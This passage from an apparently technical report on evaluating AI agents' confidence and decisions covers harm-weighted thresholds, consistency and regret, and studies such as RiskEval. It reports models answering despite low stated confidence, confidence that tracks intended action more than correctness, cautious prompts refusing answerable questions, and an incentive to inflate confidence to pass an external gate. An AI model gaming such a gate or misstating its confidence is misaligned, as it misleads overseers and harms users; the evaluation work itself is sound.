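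In the second case, B also makes the wrong decisions. Only 92 percent of its cancellations go well, below the threshold of 0.95, so the 100 cancellations together lose 68. B would gain 700 by declining them all. Its confidence of 0.99 is calibrated over the whole group but too high for the actions where mistakes are more harmful. The evaluator should therefore give each action its own cost of harm $K_i$, apply the threshold $K_i/(K_i+1)$, and check calibration separately at each level of severity.

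A few levels of harm may be enough to weight results, without rating every action separately. *Ajar* (2026), which measures how many tool calls an agent's defences wrongly leave open, sorts calls into five weighted tiers by whether the effect can be undone and how far it reaches. Without weights, a defence could score well by blocking many harmless calendar lookups while letting a funds transfer through.

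When an action can go wrong in several ways, a single confidence may not contain enough information. Derner's gate estimates the probabilities that an instruction is clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe. Carrying out an unsafe instruction costs 20, an ambiguous one 5 and an infeasible one 3. Asking about a clear instruction costs 1 and refusing it costs 4. With the remaining losses in his table, the robot should carry out an instruction only if

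$$p_{\text{clear}} > 5\,p_{\text{ambiguous}} + 2\,p_{\text{infeasible}} + 18\,p_{\text{unsafe}} .$$

Suppose an instruction is clear with probability 0.9. If the remaining 0.1 is the chance that it is ambiguous, the right-hand side is 0.5 and the robot should go ahead. If the 0.1 is the chance that it is unsafe, the right-hand side is 1.8 and the robot should ask first.

Checking the facts is another form of declining, and its value also depends on the stakes. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with 0.72 confidence in a delivery address it stored sixty days ago. The agent can reasonably use the address for routine documents but should confirm it before shipping something valuable.

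As the cost of an error rises, the best decision can move from acting to checking first, and then to declining without a check. Suppose an agent is deciding whether to ship a package, and the true probability that it has the correct address is 0.72. Declining costs 1, and a check costs 0.1 and gives the right answer 90 percent of the time. The agent should ship without checking if a wrong delivery costs less than about 1.7, and check first if it costs between 1.7 and about 21. Above that, it should decline immediately, because an address that passed the check would still be wrong 4 percent of the time.

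Wang, Wang and colleagues built a gate called AMV-Guard on this reasoning and tested it on 640 simulated tool-use cases, each run three times. AMV-Guard spent 34 percent less on checks than a fixed checking policy with the same information, and it approved 44 percent of actions, compared with 39 percent for the fixed policy. Neither policy approved a harmful action.

### If one disaster is too many

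In an expected-gain calculation, many small benefits can outweigh a disaster. Suppose an agent closes inactive customer accounts, and closing the wrong one can set off a failure with a loss 1,000 times the gain from a correct closure. If a correct closure gains 1 and each closure goes well with probability 0.9995, the expected gain per closure is $0.9995 - 0.5 = 0.4995$, so by this measure the agent should act. Over 10,000 closures the expected gain is 4,995, but the chance of at least one disaster is 99.3 percent, which makes this a bad policy for a company that couldn't survive one.

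If a disaster would end the company, a harm cost $K$ that leaves out the company's future gains is too low, and a large enough $K$ would stop the agent. Raising $K$ is right in principle, but nobody can estimate such a cost well, and the agent's decision would depend entirely on the estimate.

A hard limit doesn't require that estimate. AMV-Guard approves an action only if its expected loss is low enough and the probability of a serious loss is below a separate limit, so a large benefit can't justify an action that exceeds the second limit. Derner tested a similar cap, which blocks any instruction whose estimated probability of being unsafe exceeds a fixed level. The cap raised his gate's average loss by only 0.004 at most in any of the three test sets. But the gate had carried out no unsafe instructions without the cap, so the test doesn't show that the cap prevents harm.

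Limiting the risk of each action doesn't limit the total risk. Each of the 10,000 closures would pass a rule that the chance of disaster must be below 0.001, but to keep the chance of at least one disaster below 5 percent, the company would have to stop the agent after 102 closures. It therefore needs a limit on the combined risk of all actions. It also needs about 6,000 test actions, all harmless, before it can rely on a figure like 0.9995.

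Kiyani and colleagues judge each available action by the utility it will reach with probability at least $1 - \alpha$, rather than by its average utility. Their risk-averse user picks the action with the highest guaranteed utility, a quantity known in finance as *value at risk*. The guarantee holds on average over cases, so it can fail more often in one group of cases than in another.

The method was tested on chest X-rays, with four possible conditions and a choice of no action, antibiotics, quarantine or further tests. A rule that maximised expected utility recommended no action for more than 60 percent of patients with COVID-19. The risk-averse rule, with $\alpha = 0.02$, reduced that to less than 10 percent and lowered average utility by less than 5 percent.

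That is a large safety gain with a small downside, but the utilities explain part of it. For a healthy patient, no action was worth 10 and testing was worth 4. For a COVID-19 patient, no action was worth 0 and testing was worth 8. If a patient can only be healthy or have COVID-19, no action has the higher expected utility until the probability of COVID-19 reaches 43 percent. Few doctors would accept that threshold, so assigning a lower utility to missed cases might have prevented many of the same mistakes.

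Value at risk has a serious weakness when an agent can only act or decline, because it ignores how much harm a mistake would do. In each case, the floor for declining is 0, and the floor for acting is 1 if confidence is above $1 - \alpha$ and $-K$ if it is below. The agent therefore acts above $1 - \alpha$ however large the harm $K$ is. With $\alpha = 0.02$, recalibrated B carries out its 800 actions at 0.99 even if $K$ is 10,000, and C declines everything even if $K$ is 1. A company using this rule has to choose a smaller $\alpha$ for more harmful actions, so $\alpha$ then depends on $K$.

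*Conditional value at risk*, which Kiyani and colleagues mention as an alternative but don't study, averages the results in the worst share $\alpha$ of cases, so it reflects how bad they are. At a confidence of 0.99 and $\alpha = 0.02$, half the cases in that share would be harmful. Their average result would be $(1 - K)/2$, so the agent would decline whenever $K$ is above 1.

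## Testing whether the agent acts on its confidence

Every score so far assumes that something compares the agent's confidence with the threshold. A deployed agent may have no such step, and may state its confidence when asked but then decide whether to issue the refund without using that number.

Agent D states the same confidences as recalibrated B, 0.99 for 800 actions and 0.54 for the other 200, but it carries out all 1,000 actions regardless of $K$, the harm from a mistake. Its ECE (zero), Brier score (0.0576) and AURC (0.020) equal recalibrated B's because these metrics depend only on confidences and outcomes. D's total gain is $900 - 100K$, which is 800 at $K = 1$, 400 at $K = 5$ and −1,100 at $K = 20$. D does worse there than even Agent A, which declines every action when $K = 20$.

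### Policy consistency and regret

To tell D from B, the evaluator has to record each decision next to the confidence behind it. Wang and colleagues define two measures for this comparison. *Policy consistency* is the share of decisions that match the threshold rule applied to the agent's own confidence. With $a_i = 1$ if the agent carries out action $i$ and 0 if it declines, and $t = K/(K+1)$,

$$\text{policy consistency} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbb{1}\bigl[\,a_i = \mathbb{1}(c_i \ge t)\,\bigr] .$$

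*Regret* is the expected gain that the agent gives up, by its own estimate, when it departs from the rule. Acting at confidence $c$ is worth $c - (1-c)K$, which equals $(K+1)(c - t)$, and declining is worth nothing. A wrong decision in either direction therefore costs

$$(K+1)\,|c_i - t| ,$$

and a decision that follows the rule costs zero. Dividing by $K+1$ gives *normalised regret*, the distance between confidence and threshold in the cases where the agent broke the rule.

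At $K = 5$, D acts on a refund with confidence 0.54 when the threshold is 0.833. The regret per refund is 6 × (0.833 − 0.54) = 1.76. Over 200 such refunds the total is 352, which equals the difference between B's total gain and D's.

| Harm cost $K$ | Gain of recalibrated B | Gain of D | D's policy consistency | D's total regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 800 | 100% | 0 |
| 5 | 752 | 400 | 80% | 352 |
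| 20 | 632 | −1,100 | 80% | 1,732 |

At $K = 1$ the two agents are indistinguishable, because acting on everything is the right policy for both. An evaluator who tests only one low value of $K$, the penalty for harm, will therefore miss the fault. Consistency is also the same at $K = 5$ and $K = 20$, although the loss is five times as large at $K = 20$, so the evaluator needs to report regret as well.

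Neither measure uses outcomes, so the evaluator needs only a log of confidences and decisions. This also makes the measures easy to satisfy. An agent that states a confidence of 1.00 for every action and carries out every action has perfect consistency and zero regret, however much harm a wrong action would do. The regret in the table matches the real loss only because D's confidences are calibrated.

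### Raising the penalty for a wrong answer

Wang and colleagues used these measures in an experiment called RiskEval. They gave ten models questions from HLE (very hard expert questions), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school arithmetic problems). Each prompt included the scoring rule, which gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty of between 0.1 and 100 for a wrong answer. They asked for an answer and a numerical confidence but didn't mention a threshold. A model that applied the threshold correctly would answer almost everything at a penalty of 0.1, where the threshold is 0.09, and only what it was nearly certain of at a penalty of 100, where the threshold is 0.99.

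The models went on answering almost every question as the penalty rose, and their stated confidence stayed flat too. The table gives some of the results, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. Utility is the average score divided by $K+1$, so abstaining from every question scores 0 and answering every question scores the accuracy minus the threshold. The last column shows what each model would have scored if a program had applied the threshold to its stated confidence.

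| Test | Model | ECE | Average confidence | Policy consistency | Utility, own decisions | Utility, rule imposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.499 | 0.89 | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| HLE | GPT-5-nano | 0.479 | 0.51 | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPQA | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.066 | 0.95 | 42% | −0.063 | 0.007 |
| GPQA | GPT-5-nano | 0.089 | 0.68 | 0.5% | −0.274 | 0.000 |
| GSM8K | GPT-5-nano | 0.157 | 0.81 | 2% | 0.005 | 0.002 |
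| GSM8K | Gemma 3n | 0.148 | 1.00 | 98% | −0.106 | −0.099 |

The HLE results are the most dramatic but not the best evidence. All ten models were badly calibrated on HLE, with an ECE between 0.47 and 0.85, so overconfidence caused much of their loss. The imposed rule raised every model's utility, by 0.31 to 0.69, but all ten still scored below zero and would have done better by abstaining from every question. The improvement shows that the models should have abstained more, but it is weak evidence about whether their confidence could be used to choose which questions to answer.

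GPQA is a cleaner test. GPT-5-nano's calibration error was only 0.089 there. With an average confidence of 0.68, it should have abstained on nearly every question at these penalties, but its decisions matched its confidence in only one of 200 cases. GPT-5-nano is a real model with the same fault as Agent D. Gemini 3 Flash was consistent in only 42 percent of cases, but its normalised regret was 0.029, against 0.284 for GPT-5-nano. Many of its lapses were answers given at about 0.95 confidence when the threshold was 0.99, which is a much smaller mistake than GPT-5-nano's.

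The two GSM8K rows show how consistency can mislead. Gemma 3n looks almost perfectly consistent because its stated confidence was near certainty and it answered accordingly, but it was wrong about 15 percent of the time and lost heavily. GPT-5-nano looks very inconsistent because it kept answering at a stated confidence of 0.81, yet it was nearly always right, and its own decisions scored slightly better than following the rule would have.

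RiskEval has other limits. The models it tested are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and answering an exam question is very different from cancelling a booking. The prompt also put each model in the role of a test-taker, and a model that has learned to guess on tests where a blank answer earns nothing may keep doing so here. Wang and colleagues suspect that training and leaderboards encourage such guessing.

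### Thresholds that nobody chose

An agent that departs from the rule may have the wrong threshold or the wrong idea of its own accuracy. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju separated the two by telling the model how accurate it was likely to be. They used recorded human decisions from four areas: whether hotel guests kept their bookings, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers found a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. (They also ran a set of moral dilemmas as a check and report it separately.) Each case came with a note, for example that 91 percent of applicants with a credit score above 700 were approved. The model first predicted the human decision. It then saw its prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate to a person.

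All eight models took some account of the accuracy stated in the note, escalating less often when it was higher. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates to find its implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. These thresholds varied widely. The prompts mentioned no costs, so no threshold was wrong in itself. The last column converts each threshold into the cost ratio for which it would be right, using the escalation formula $p = 1 - c_\ell/c_w$.

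| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost of an error, in escalations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | no ratio fits |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | no ratio fits |

A threshold above 100 percent means that the fitted line predicts escalation more than half the time even when the model is sure to be right. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold. GPT-5-mini behaved as if an error were twice as bad as an escalation, and a smaller model in the same family behaved as if it were eleven times as bad. A company that swapped one for the other to save money would unintentionally change its policy on risk.

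To find out what accuracy each model assumed by default, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the note and measured how often the model escalated. They then found the accuracy at which the same model had escalated that often before. GPT-5-mini acted as if it were right 80 percent of the time, and it was right 78 percent of the time. These averages matched by coincidence, as the model underestimated its accuracy by 38 percentage points in one group of loan cases and overestimated it by 27 in one group of comments. Despite the close averages, it would send a clerk loan decisions it could have handled and keep comments it was getting wrong.

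Inferring these beliefs from behaviour gives only rough estimates. Several models' escalation curves rose and fell instead of declining steadily, so one escalation rate could correspond to more than one accuracy. The straight-line fit also pools four quite different tasks. The differences between models are too large for these problems to explain away, but an evaluator shouldn't rely on the second digit of a threshold.

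### Decisions that move when confidence doesn't

The models in RiskEval kept to a policy they should have changed, but models can also change a policy they should keep. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) asked 12 models whether a share price would be higher ten trading days later, which is close to a coin flip. A model could give a probability, search the web (which could not reveal the future) or decline because nobody could know. The test used 40 cases, half of them with rising prices, and varied how much market data came with the question.

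The models committed to an answer 6.5 percent of the time when given only the question, 14.8 percent when also given two past prices, and 54.0 percent when given a full panel of technical indicators. When the panel visibly belonged to a different company, the rate fell to 3.5 percent. The stated probabilities barely changed. Their average distance from 50 percent was 4.7 points with only the question and 7.7 with the full panel.

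The 257 answers given with the full panel were worse than useless as forecasts. (These are probabilities that the price will rise, not that answering will go well.) Their Brier score was 0.281, when always saying 50 percent would have scored 0.250. The CORP method splits it into

$$\underbrace{0.0391}_{\text{miscalibration}} - \underbrace{0.0081}_{\text{discrimination}} + \underbrace{0.2500}_{\text{uncertainty}} .$$

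The AUROC was 0.346, so a price that rose usually had a lower stated probability of rising than one that fell. When the stated probability was 55 to 65 percent, the price rose 35 percent of the time, and when it was 35 to 45 percent, the price rose 67 percent of the time. CORP's discrimination is close to zero instead of negative because the method treats a reversed order as noise. Comparing averages would not have revealed the reversal, since the mean forecast was 49.1 percent and 50.6 percent of the prices rose.

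ECE varied with the number of bins: 0.079 with five, 0.211 with ten and 0.208 with fifteen. With five bins, forecasts of 45 and 55 percent fell in the same bin, where their opposite errors probably cancelled.

The reversed order may not last. The models tended to extrapolate the recent trend and agreed with one another 90 percent of the time, so most of them would be wrong together in a period when trends reversed. In another period, the same habit might have produced a score above 0.5. The jump in commitment doesn't depend on whether the reversed order lasts.

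Aggarwal ruled out some simple explanations by asking matched questions that could be answered from the panel, such as whether a particular indicator was above 42.6. In a later run on cryptocurrency, sport and weather, the 12 models never declined such a question in 864 attempts and got one wrong out of 859 answers, so they could read the panels. Whether the data were true also made little difference. In another experiment with 24 events, models committed 24.5 percent of the time with a sparse panel, 37.6 percent with a full one, and 36.8 percent with a full panel on which every number came from some other date.

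The average in that experiment also hides large differences between models. Three models, all from Anthropic, accounted for nearly all of the effect. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, committed 4 percent of the time with the sparse panel and 63 percent with the full one. Three others committed nearly always, four never did (though one of those mostly produced unreadable output), and two responded weakly to the change in panel. Rates also varied within a model, so an evaluator can't assume that a rate measured on one kind of case will hold for another. Claude Opus 4.8 committed on 12.5 percent of full panels here and on 86 percent in the run with sport and weather, while Claude Haiku 4.5 committed on 46 percent here and on none there.

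It is debatable how bad the commitments were. Aggarwal counts any answer as a commitment, even one of 51 percent. Counting only probabilities at least 15 points away from 50 reduces the rate with the full panel from 54.0 to 7.5 percent. An answer of "52 percent" may not harm a client who reads it, but it will harm a trading agent that buys on it. The prompt gave no costs, so the experiment can't settle which way of counting is better. Aggarwal is a single independent researcher, but has released the code and every model output, so others can recompute the figures.

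### Is the stated number the belief behind the decision?

Consistency and regret treat the agent's stated confidence as what it believes. If the agent bases its decisions on something else, a mismatch between its stated confidence and its actions might mean only that it reports its beliefs badly. Wang and colleagues concede this about RiskEval.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that asks a model for a probability and, in a separate conversation, for a decision. If the stated probability reflects all the information the model has about the outcome, then among cases with the same stated probability, the decision should not help predict the outcome. If it does, the model has information that its stated probability leaves out.

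Suppose an agent states a confidence of 0.54 for 200 refunds, as recalibrated B does, but carries out only 100 of them. In the sandbox, 88 of those go well, while only 20 of the 100 it declined would have gone well. Its decisions therefore reflect information missing from its stated confidence. At $K = 5$, the threshold rule would decline all 200 for a gain of zero, while the agent's own choices gain 88 − 12 × 5 = 28. Yet the regret formula would assign the agent a regret of 176 for the 100 refunds it carried out. The evaluator should compare the gain from an agent's own choices with the gain from the threshold rule before imposing the rule on it.

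In medical diagnosis tasks, Yamin and colleagues found that models' decisions did contain extra information, though the difference was small for the strongest models. Because their method makes no assumption about what the model values, it would not flag Agent D. D's decision never varies, so it can't reveal anything, and always acting is what somebody with a harm cost below about 1.17 would do. Detecting D's failure requires stating a harm cost.

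An agent's stated confidence may reflect what it is about to do. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and chose between giving it to a user and saying "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted that choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average across 46 combinations of model, test, prompt and rating scale. Confidence read from the probabilities of the answer words showed no reliable difference between the two predictions.

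Even when confidence is a good estimate of correctness, it can be expected to predict abstention better than it predicts correctness. If a model abstains whenever its confidence is below 0.6, confidence predicts the decision perfectly and correctness only partly. Kumaran therefore took the four models that answered without reasoning first and removed the part of their stated confidence that word probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). In one of the models, Gemma 4, a simple classifier reading the internal activity just after the answer predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94 and correctness with only 0.66.

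High consistency between an agent's confidence and its actions may be easy to achieve. If the confidence partly reflects what the agent intends to do, the two will agree whether or not those intentions are sound. Consistency is useful to an evaluator only if the confidence also separates good outcomes from bad ones.

Other work finds a closer link between confidence and decisions. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) measured confidence in one round of questions and offered the option of abstaining in another. In GPT-4o, the earlier confidence predicted abstention far better than question difficulty did, with an implicit confidence threshold of about 77 percent. They also changed confidence in Gemma 3 27B by adding patterns of internal activity taken from its more and less confident answers. The abstention rate ranged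 from 66.5 percent when they lowered confidence to 7.0 percent when they raised it. However, the patterns came from cases that also differed in how strongly the model leaned towards abstaining, so the experiment may have affected the decision directly as well as through confidence.

When Kumaran and colleagues told the models to abstain below a given confidence, abstention rose with the threshold, but the models followed it only loosely. When GPT-4o was 80 percent confident, it still abstained half the time, even though the instructed threshold was only 46 percent. The original wording had little effect on Gemma 3, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that worked best. They left a fifth model out of the analysis because it almost never abstained. The results therefore cover only models that could be prompted to abstain.

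The most favourable evidence comes from Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision. For the most capable models, a single number per case, interpreted as a degree of belief, predicted the other answers well. One stated probability did over 90 percent as well as a belief estimated from all the other answers. For weak models it did much worse.

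Smolin and Wilder also gave models the same decision rule in three forms: as a probability threshold, as penalties for the two kinds of error, and as a bet. GPT-5.6 Terra came close to the right threshold in every form. Two weaker models missed it by more, and their thresholds changed with the wording. For example, they were often higher when the rule was stated as a bet.

The contrast with RiskEval may come from the models. GPT-5.6 Terra is considerably stronger than anything in RiskEval, and Smolin and Wilder find that coherence rises with capability. Capability can't fully explain the contrast, since GPT-5.4 committed on every unpredictable question in Aggarwal's run on cryptocurrency, sport and weather, while much smaller models declined most of them. The tasks also differ. Smolin and Wilder always asked for a choice between two courses of action, whereas RiskEval's models had to hold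 back an answer they had just worked out. An earlier paper, *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025), found that models often bet against their own stated beliefs, so the link between confidence and action was weak until recently even for bets. None of these experiments involved an agent with a payment tool and a long conversation behind it, so a company would be unwise to assume that its agent will behave like the most coherent models tested.

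### Applying the threshold outside the agent

The simplest remedy is to have a program decide instead of the agent. The program runs between the agent and the payment tool, reads the stated confidence, looks up the harm cost and blocks the call if the confidence is below the threshold. With this program, Agent D gains exactly as much as recalibrated Agent B.

In Aggarwal's data, six open models reported how much predictive edge they thought they had. A cut-off on the reported edge separated answerable from unanswerable questions with 83.7 percent accuracy, compared with 67.9 percent for the models' own decisions. The 83.7 percent is somewhat too high because the cut-off was chosen to work best on those same questions.

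The program's decisions can only be as good as the confidence scores it uses. On HLE, all ten of RiskEval's models scored lower with the rule than if they had abstained from every question. Terven and colleagues used a separately trained judge, which improved the choice of answers on one set of factual questions. On a second set, it beat the original filter but still scored below abstaining from everything. On GSM8K, the rule slightly lowered GPT-5-nano's score because the model's stated confidence was too low. Recalibration on the company's own cases should fix this underconfidence. It can also stop the losses on HLE, though perhaps only by blocking every answer.

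If the agent learns through further training that stating a confidence above 0.83 gets its refunds approved, it also has an incentive to exaggerate its confidence, as Lovén and colleagues describe. The company should therefore keep checking stated confidence against outcomes after it installs the program.

### Stating the costs and asking for reasoning

A simpler remedy is to tell the agent how bad a wrong decision is compared with an escalation. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju added a sentence saying that a wrong decision is four times as bad, which means the model should escalate when its accuracy is below 75 percent. They then counted how often the model chose correctly between deciding and escalating, given the accuracy stated in the note.

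| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy note only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| With costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| With more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| With costs and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Neither reasoning nor being given the costs helped Qwen much alone. Reasoning improved its predictions but also made it escalate less, and the costs had little effect unless it could reason about them. GPT-5-mini, which always reasons a little, improved with each change. Even with the best combination, about one decision in eight was wrong, though the problem amounts to comparing a number in the prompt with 75.

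RiskEval's prompts also stated the penalties, and two of its models reasoned at length, but those two abstained no more readily than the others. Telling the models to use their confidence in deciding whether to answer made no visible difference either. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's models were also given an external accuracy figure. A model may be able to make the comparison when it is given both numbers, but not when it has to supply one itself.

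Splitting the task into separate prompts can help an agent act on its confidence. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) tested a chain of prompts, each building on the last, on GPQA questions with a penalty of 8 for a wrong answer. DeepSeek-R1's average score was −1.68 when the prompt didn't mention the penalty, −1.41 when it did, and −0.23 with the chain. Asking for the same steps in a single prompt left the score at −1.68. With low penalties, the chain hurt performance because the models kept refusing questions even when a guess was worth making. An evaluator who tests a cautious prompt only with high penalties will miss this problem.

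Aggarwal added one paragraph telling the models to classify the question as knowable or not before acting, and commitment with the full panel fell from 54.0 to 10.2 percent. An instruction of the same length to be thorough and diligent reduced it only to 47.6 percent, so the content mattered more than the length. The models classified the question as unknowable 90 percent of the time, and after that they almost never answered it. They could evidently make this judgment but had not been making it without being told to.

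### Training the agent to follow the rule

Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the desired behaviour, gives the strongest results and the clearest failures. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of how to read the accuracy from the note, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with the cost of escalating. Afterwards the model chose correctly in 98 to 100 percent of cases, at cost ratios from 2 to 50, under several wordings and on the film ratings, which it had not been trained on.

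Without the accuracy note, the model kept to the same reasoning but made up an accuracy, typically between 75 and 85 percent, and got about 84 percent of decisions right. That figure overstates how well it decided, because at a cost ratio of 50 almost any guess leads to the right decision. At a ratio of 4, where the threshold is 75 percent, only 48 to 68 percent of its decisions were right. The model had learned the arithmetic from its training but not how often it was right. A booking agent is seldom told its accuracy, so this training would help only if the company also supplied a calibrated estimate for each refund.

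Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good decisions as it practises, could in principle teach both. Terven and colleagues tried it on Qwen3-14B with a reward that penalised mistakes according to the requested threshold. They could not establish a consistent gain over 12 runs covering four variants. Each run used only 504 questions, so larger runs might have done better.

Aggarwal trained a much smaller model, with 3 billion parameters, on 540 invented cases about dice, coins, jars and timers. On the original 40 share-price cases, the model never committed at any level of evidence, but it still answered the questions that the data could settle. Since questions about the future were usually unknowable, it might have learned only to decline anything in the future tense. A control set ruled this out, because the model answered 96 percent of the questions about the future that it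 could work out, such as whether a timer would ring before the hour, and declined every question about a die already rolled and covered.

The trained behavior persisted only when the response format left the model room to reason. When the format allowed only a decision and a probability, accuracy on answerable questions fell from 89–99 percent to 46–78 percent, depending on the training run. On unknowable questions, the model in most runs called the useless search tool instead of declining. In one run of a variant with slightly fewer training cases, the model committed on all 48 cryptocurrency and weather questions and attached a probability to each. Many companies require their agents to produce short, machine-readable output like the format that caused this failure. Evaluators should therefore test a fine-tuned agent with the exact prompt and output format it will have in use, and repeat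 the test whenever either changes.

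## Scoring agents that take many steps

The scores so far treat each action as a separate decision. Moving a customer to an earlier flight takes several actions, such as finding her booking, cancelling the old seat and buying the new one. The agent may be well calibrated on each of them and still be badly wrong about the chance that she ends up on the earlier flight. Each action also changes what the agent can do next, so declining to act may be harmless before it cancels the old seat but very harmful afterwards, when she has no seat at all.

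### From steps to whole tasks

If a task succeeds only when every step succeeds, the obvious way to estimate its chance of success is to multiply the steps' confidences. Lin and colleagues show with a two-step example that this estimate can be wrong even when the confidence at each step is perfectly calibrated. Both steps depend on one toss of a fair coin. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 0.5 is calibrated for both, and the product is 0.25. But the task succeeds half the time if both steps succeed on heads, and never succeeds if the first step succeeds on heads and the second on tails.

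The first case resembles an agent that uses the same travel date for the cancellation and the new booking, since a single misreading ruins both. In general, for two steps with success probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$,

$$P(\text{both succeed}) = p_1 p_2 + \underbrace{\rho \sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}}_{\text{covariance}},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two outcomes. In the coin example the covariance is $0.25\rho$, which adds 0.25 when $\rho = 1$ and subtracts 0.25 when $\rho = -1$. The separate confidences contain no information about $\rho$.

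Multiplication is exact if each factor is the chance that a step succeeds *given that all the earlier steps did*. For the second toss-dependent step, that chance is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. An agent can't easily report this chance because it may not have noticed an earlier mistake.

Overconfidence at each step makes the product too high, while positive correlation between step outcomes makes it too low. Lin and colleagues measured the first effect on chains of four unrelated questions, where calibration errors of 0.16 to 0.20 per step grew to between 0.36 and 0.53 for the whole chain. They measured the second in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. With one model, Qwen3.5-9B, the success rates of the first 20 steps multiplied to 49 percent, but the agent got all 20 right 62 percent of the time.

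Multiplying the success probabilities of the steps assumes that the task succeeds only if every step does. This assumption fails for an agent that can retry, because the task may succeed even after a step has failed. It is simpler to ask for the probability that the whole task will succeed.

### Calibration at checkpoints

The agent can give this probability at several *checkpoints* during the task, for example after every step. Let $\hat{R}_t$ be its estimate at checkpoint $t$ and $Y$ the final outcome. Lin and colleagues call the estimate calibrated if, for each $t$ separately,

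$$P(Y = 1 \mid \hat{R}_t = r) = r \quad \text{for every value } r \text{ that the agent uses,}$$

counting only the tasks that are still running at checkpoint $t$.

Their metric, TC-ECE (trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error), pairs every estimate with the final outcome of its task, puts the pairs from all checkpoints into one set of bins, and computes the ECE as usual. It doesn't require judging whether each step was right, but it is weaker than the definition because errors at different checkpoints can cancel out.

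Suppose the booking agent starts 100 tasks and states 0.6 for each. Fifty finish quickly and succeed. The other 50 reach a second checkpoint, where the agent again states 0.6, and 20 of them succeed. At the first checkpoint, 70 percent of tasks go on to succeed, so the agent is underconfident by 0.1. At the second, only 40 percent do, so it is overconfident by 0.2. Pooling the checkpoints gives 150 estimates of 0.6, of which 90, or 60 percent, belong to tasks that succeed, so the TC-ECE is zero.

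Lin and colleagues therefore also report each stage's *signed gap*, the average stated probability minus the success rate. A positive gap means overconfidence.

### Stated confidence and the step number

They tested four models. Two answered 300 questions from HotpotQA, which requires searching for facts in several documents, with a limit of six steps. The other two attempted ALFWorld tasks with a limit of 50 steps. (The chains of four questions were the third experiment.)

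| Task | Model | TC-ECE | Early gap | Late gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.125 | −0.096 | +0.286 |
| HotpotQA | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.248 | +0.245 | +0.608 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.209 | −0.117 | +0.420 |
| ALFWorld | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.650 | +0.301 | +0.832 |

All four models were overconfident late in the task, more so than at the start. Qwen2.5-32B's gap on HotpotQA rose from −0.166 at the first step to +0.320 at the sixth, a change that its TC-ECE of 0.125 does not reflect. Recalibrating the pooled estimates with isotonic regression cut the TC-ECE to 0.028 but left the late gaps almost as large as before.

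Lin and colleagues compared stated confidence with a baseline that used only the number of steps taken. On ALFWorld the baseline was better calibrated and separated successes from failures far better, with an AUROC of 0.755 against 0.533 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.768 against 0.293 for Llama. The step number is informative because successful attempts finish early, while failing ones run on towards the limit. Llama's confidence did worse than chance because it tended to be higher in attempts that failed. Recalibration brought its TC-ECE below 0.001 and its AUROC to 0.498, so Llama's confidence, like Agent A's, was well calibrated but did not separate successes from failures.

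The comparison came out differently on HotpotQA. Gemini's stated confidence ranked its attempts clearly better than the step number did, though it was much worse calibrated. Qwen2.5-32B's confidence had a slightly higher AUROC than the step number (0.591 against 0.562), but the difference isn't significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. An evaluator has to run the step-number baseline on the company's own tasks to find out whether the agent's confidence adds anything. The baseline must use only the steps taken so far, because nobody knows the final length while the task is running. Including the final length raised the baseline's AUROC on HotpotQA from 0.562 to 0.645.

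The evidence on long tasks comes from two small open models. Gemini's attempts averaged only 2.7 steps, and its late gap is based on only 13 checkpoints, so the strongest current agents may behave differently over 50 steps.

### Hard tasks and bad attempts

A high AUROC at a checkpoint may mean only that confidence is lower on hard tasks. That helps the company decide which tasks to give the agent, but it doesn't show whether a particular attempt has gone wrong. An evaluator can test whether confidence distinguishes failed attempts from successful ones by running each task several times and comparing only attempts at the same task.

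Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, tested predictors of success on 147,002 recorded runs of coding agents. A predictor based only on the success rate of other attempts at the same task reached an AUROC of 0.97 across all runs, but 0.50 within a task, because it gave every attempt the same score. Predictors that read the first 20,000 tokens of a run (a token is roughly a word) also scored about 0.50 within tasks. One of them was a small language model trained to tell good attempts from bad ones. In the largest set of runs, the within-task AUROC had risen to only 0.56 by 60,000 tokens, when 77 percent of the runs were over.

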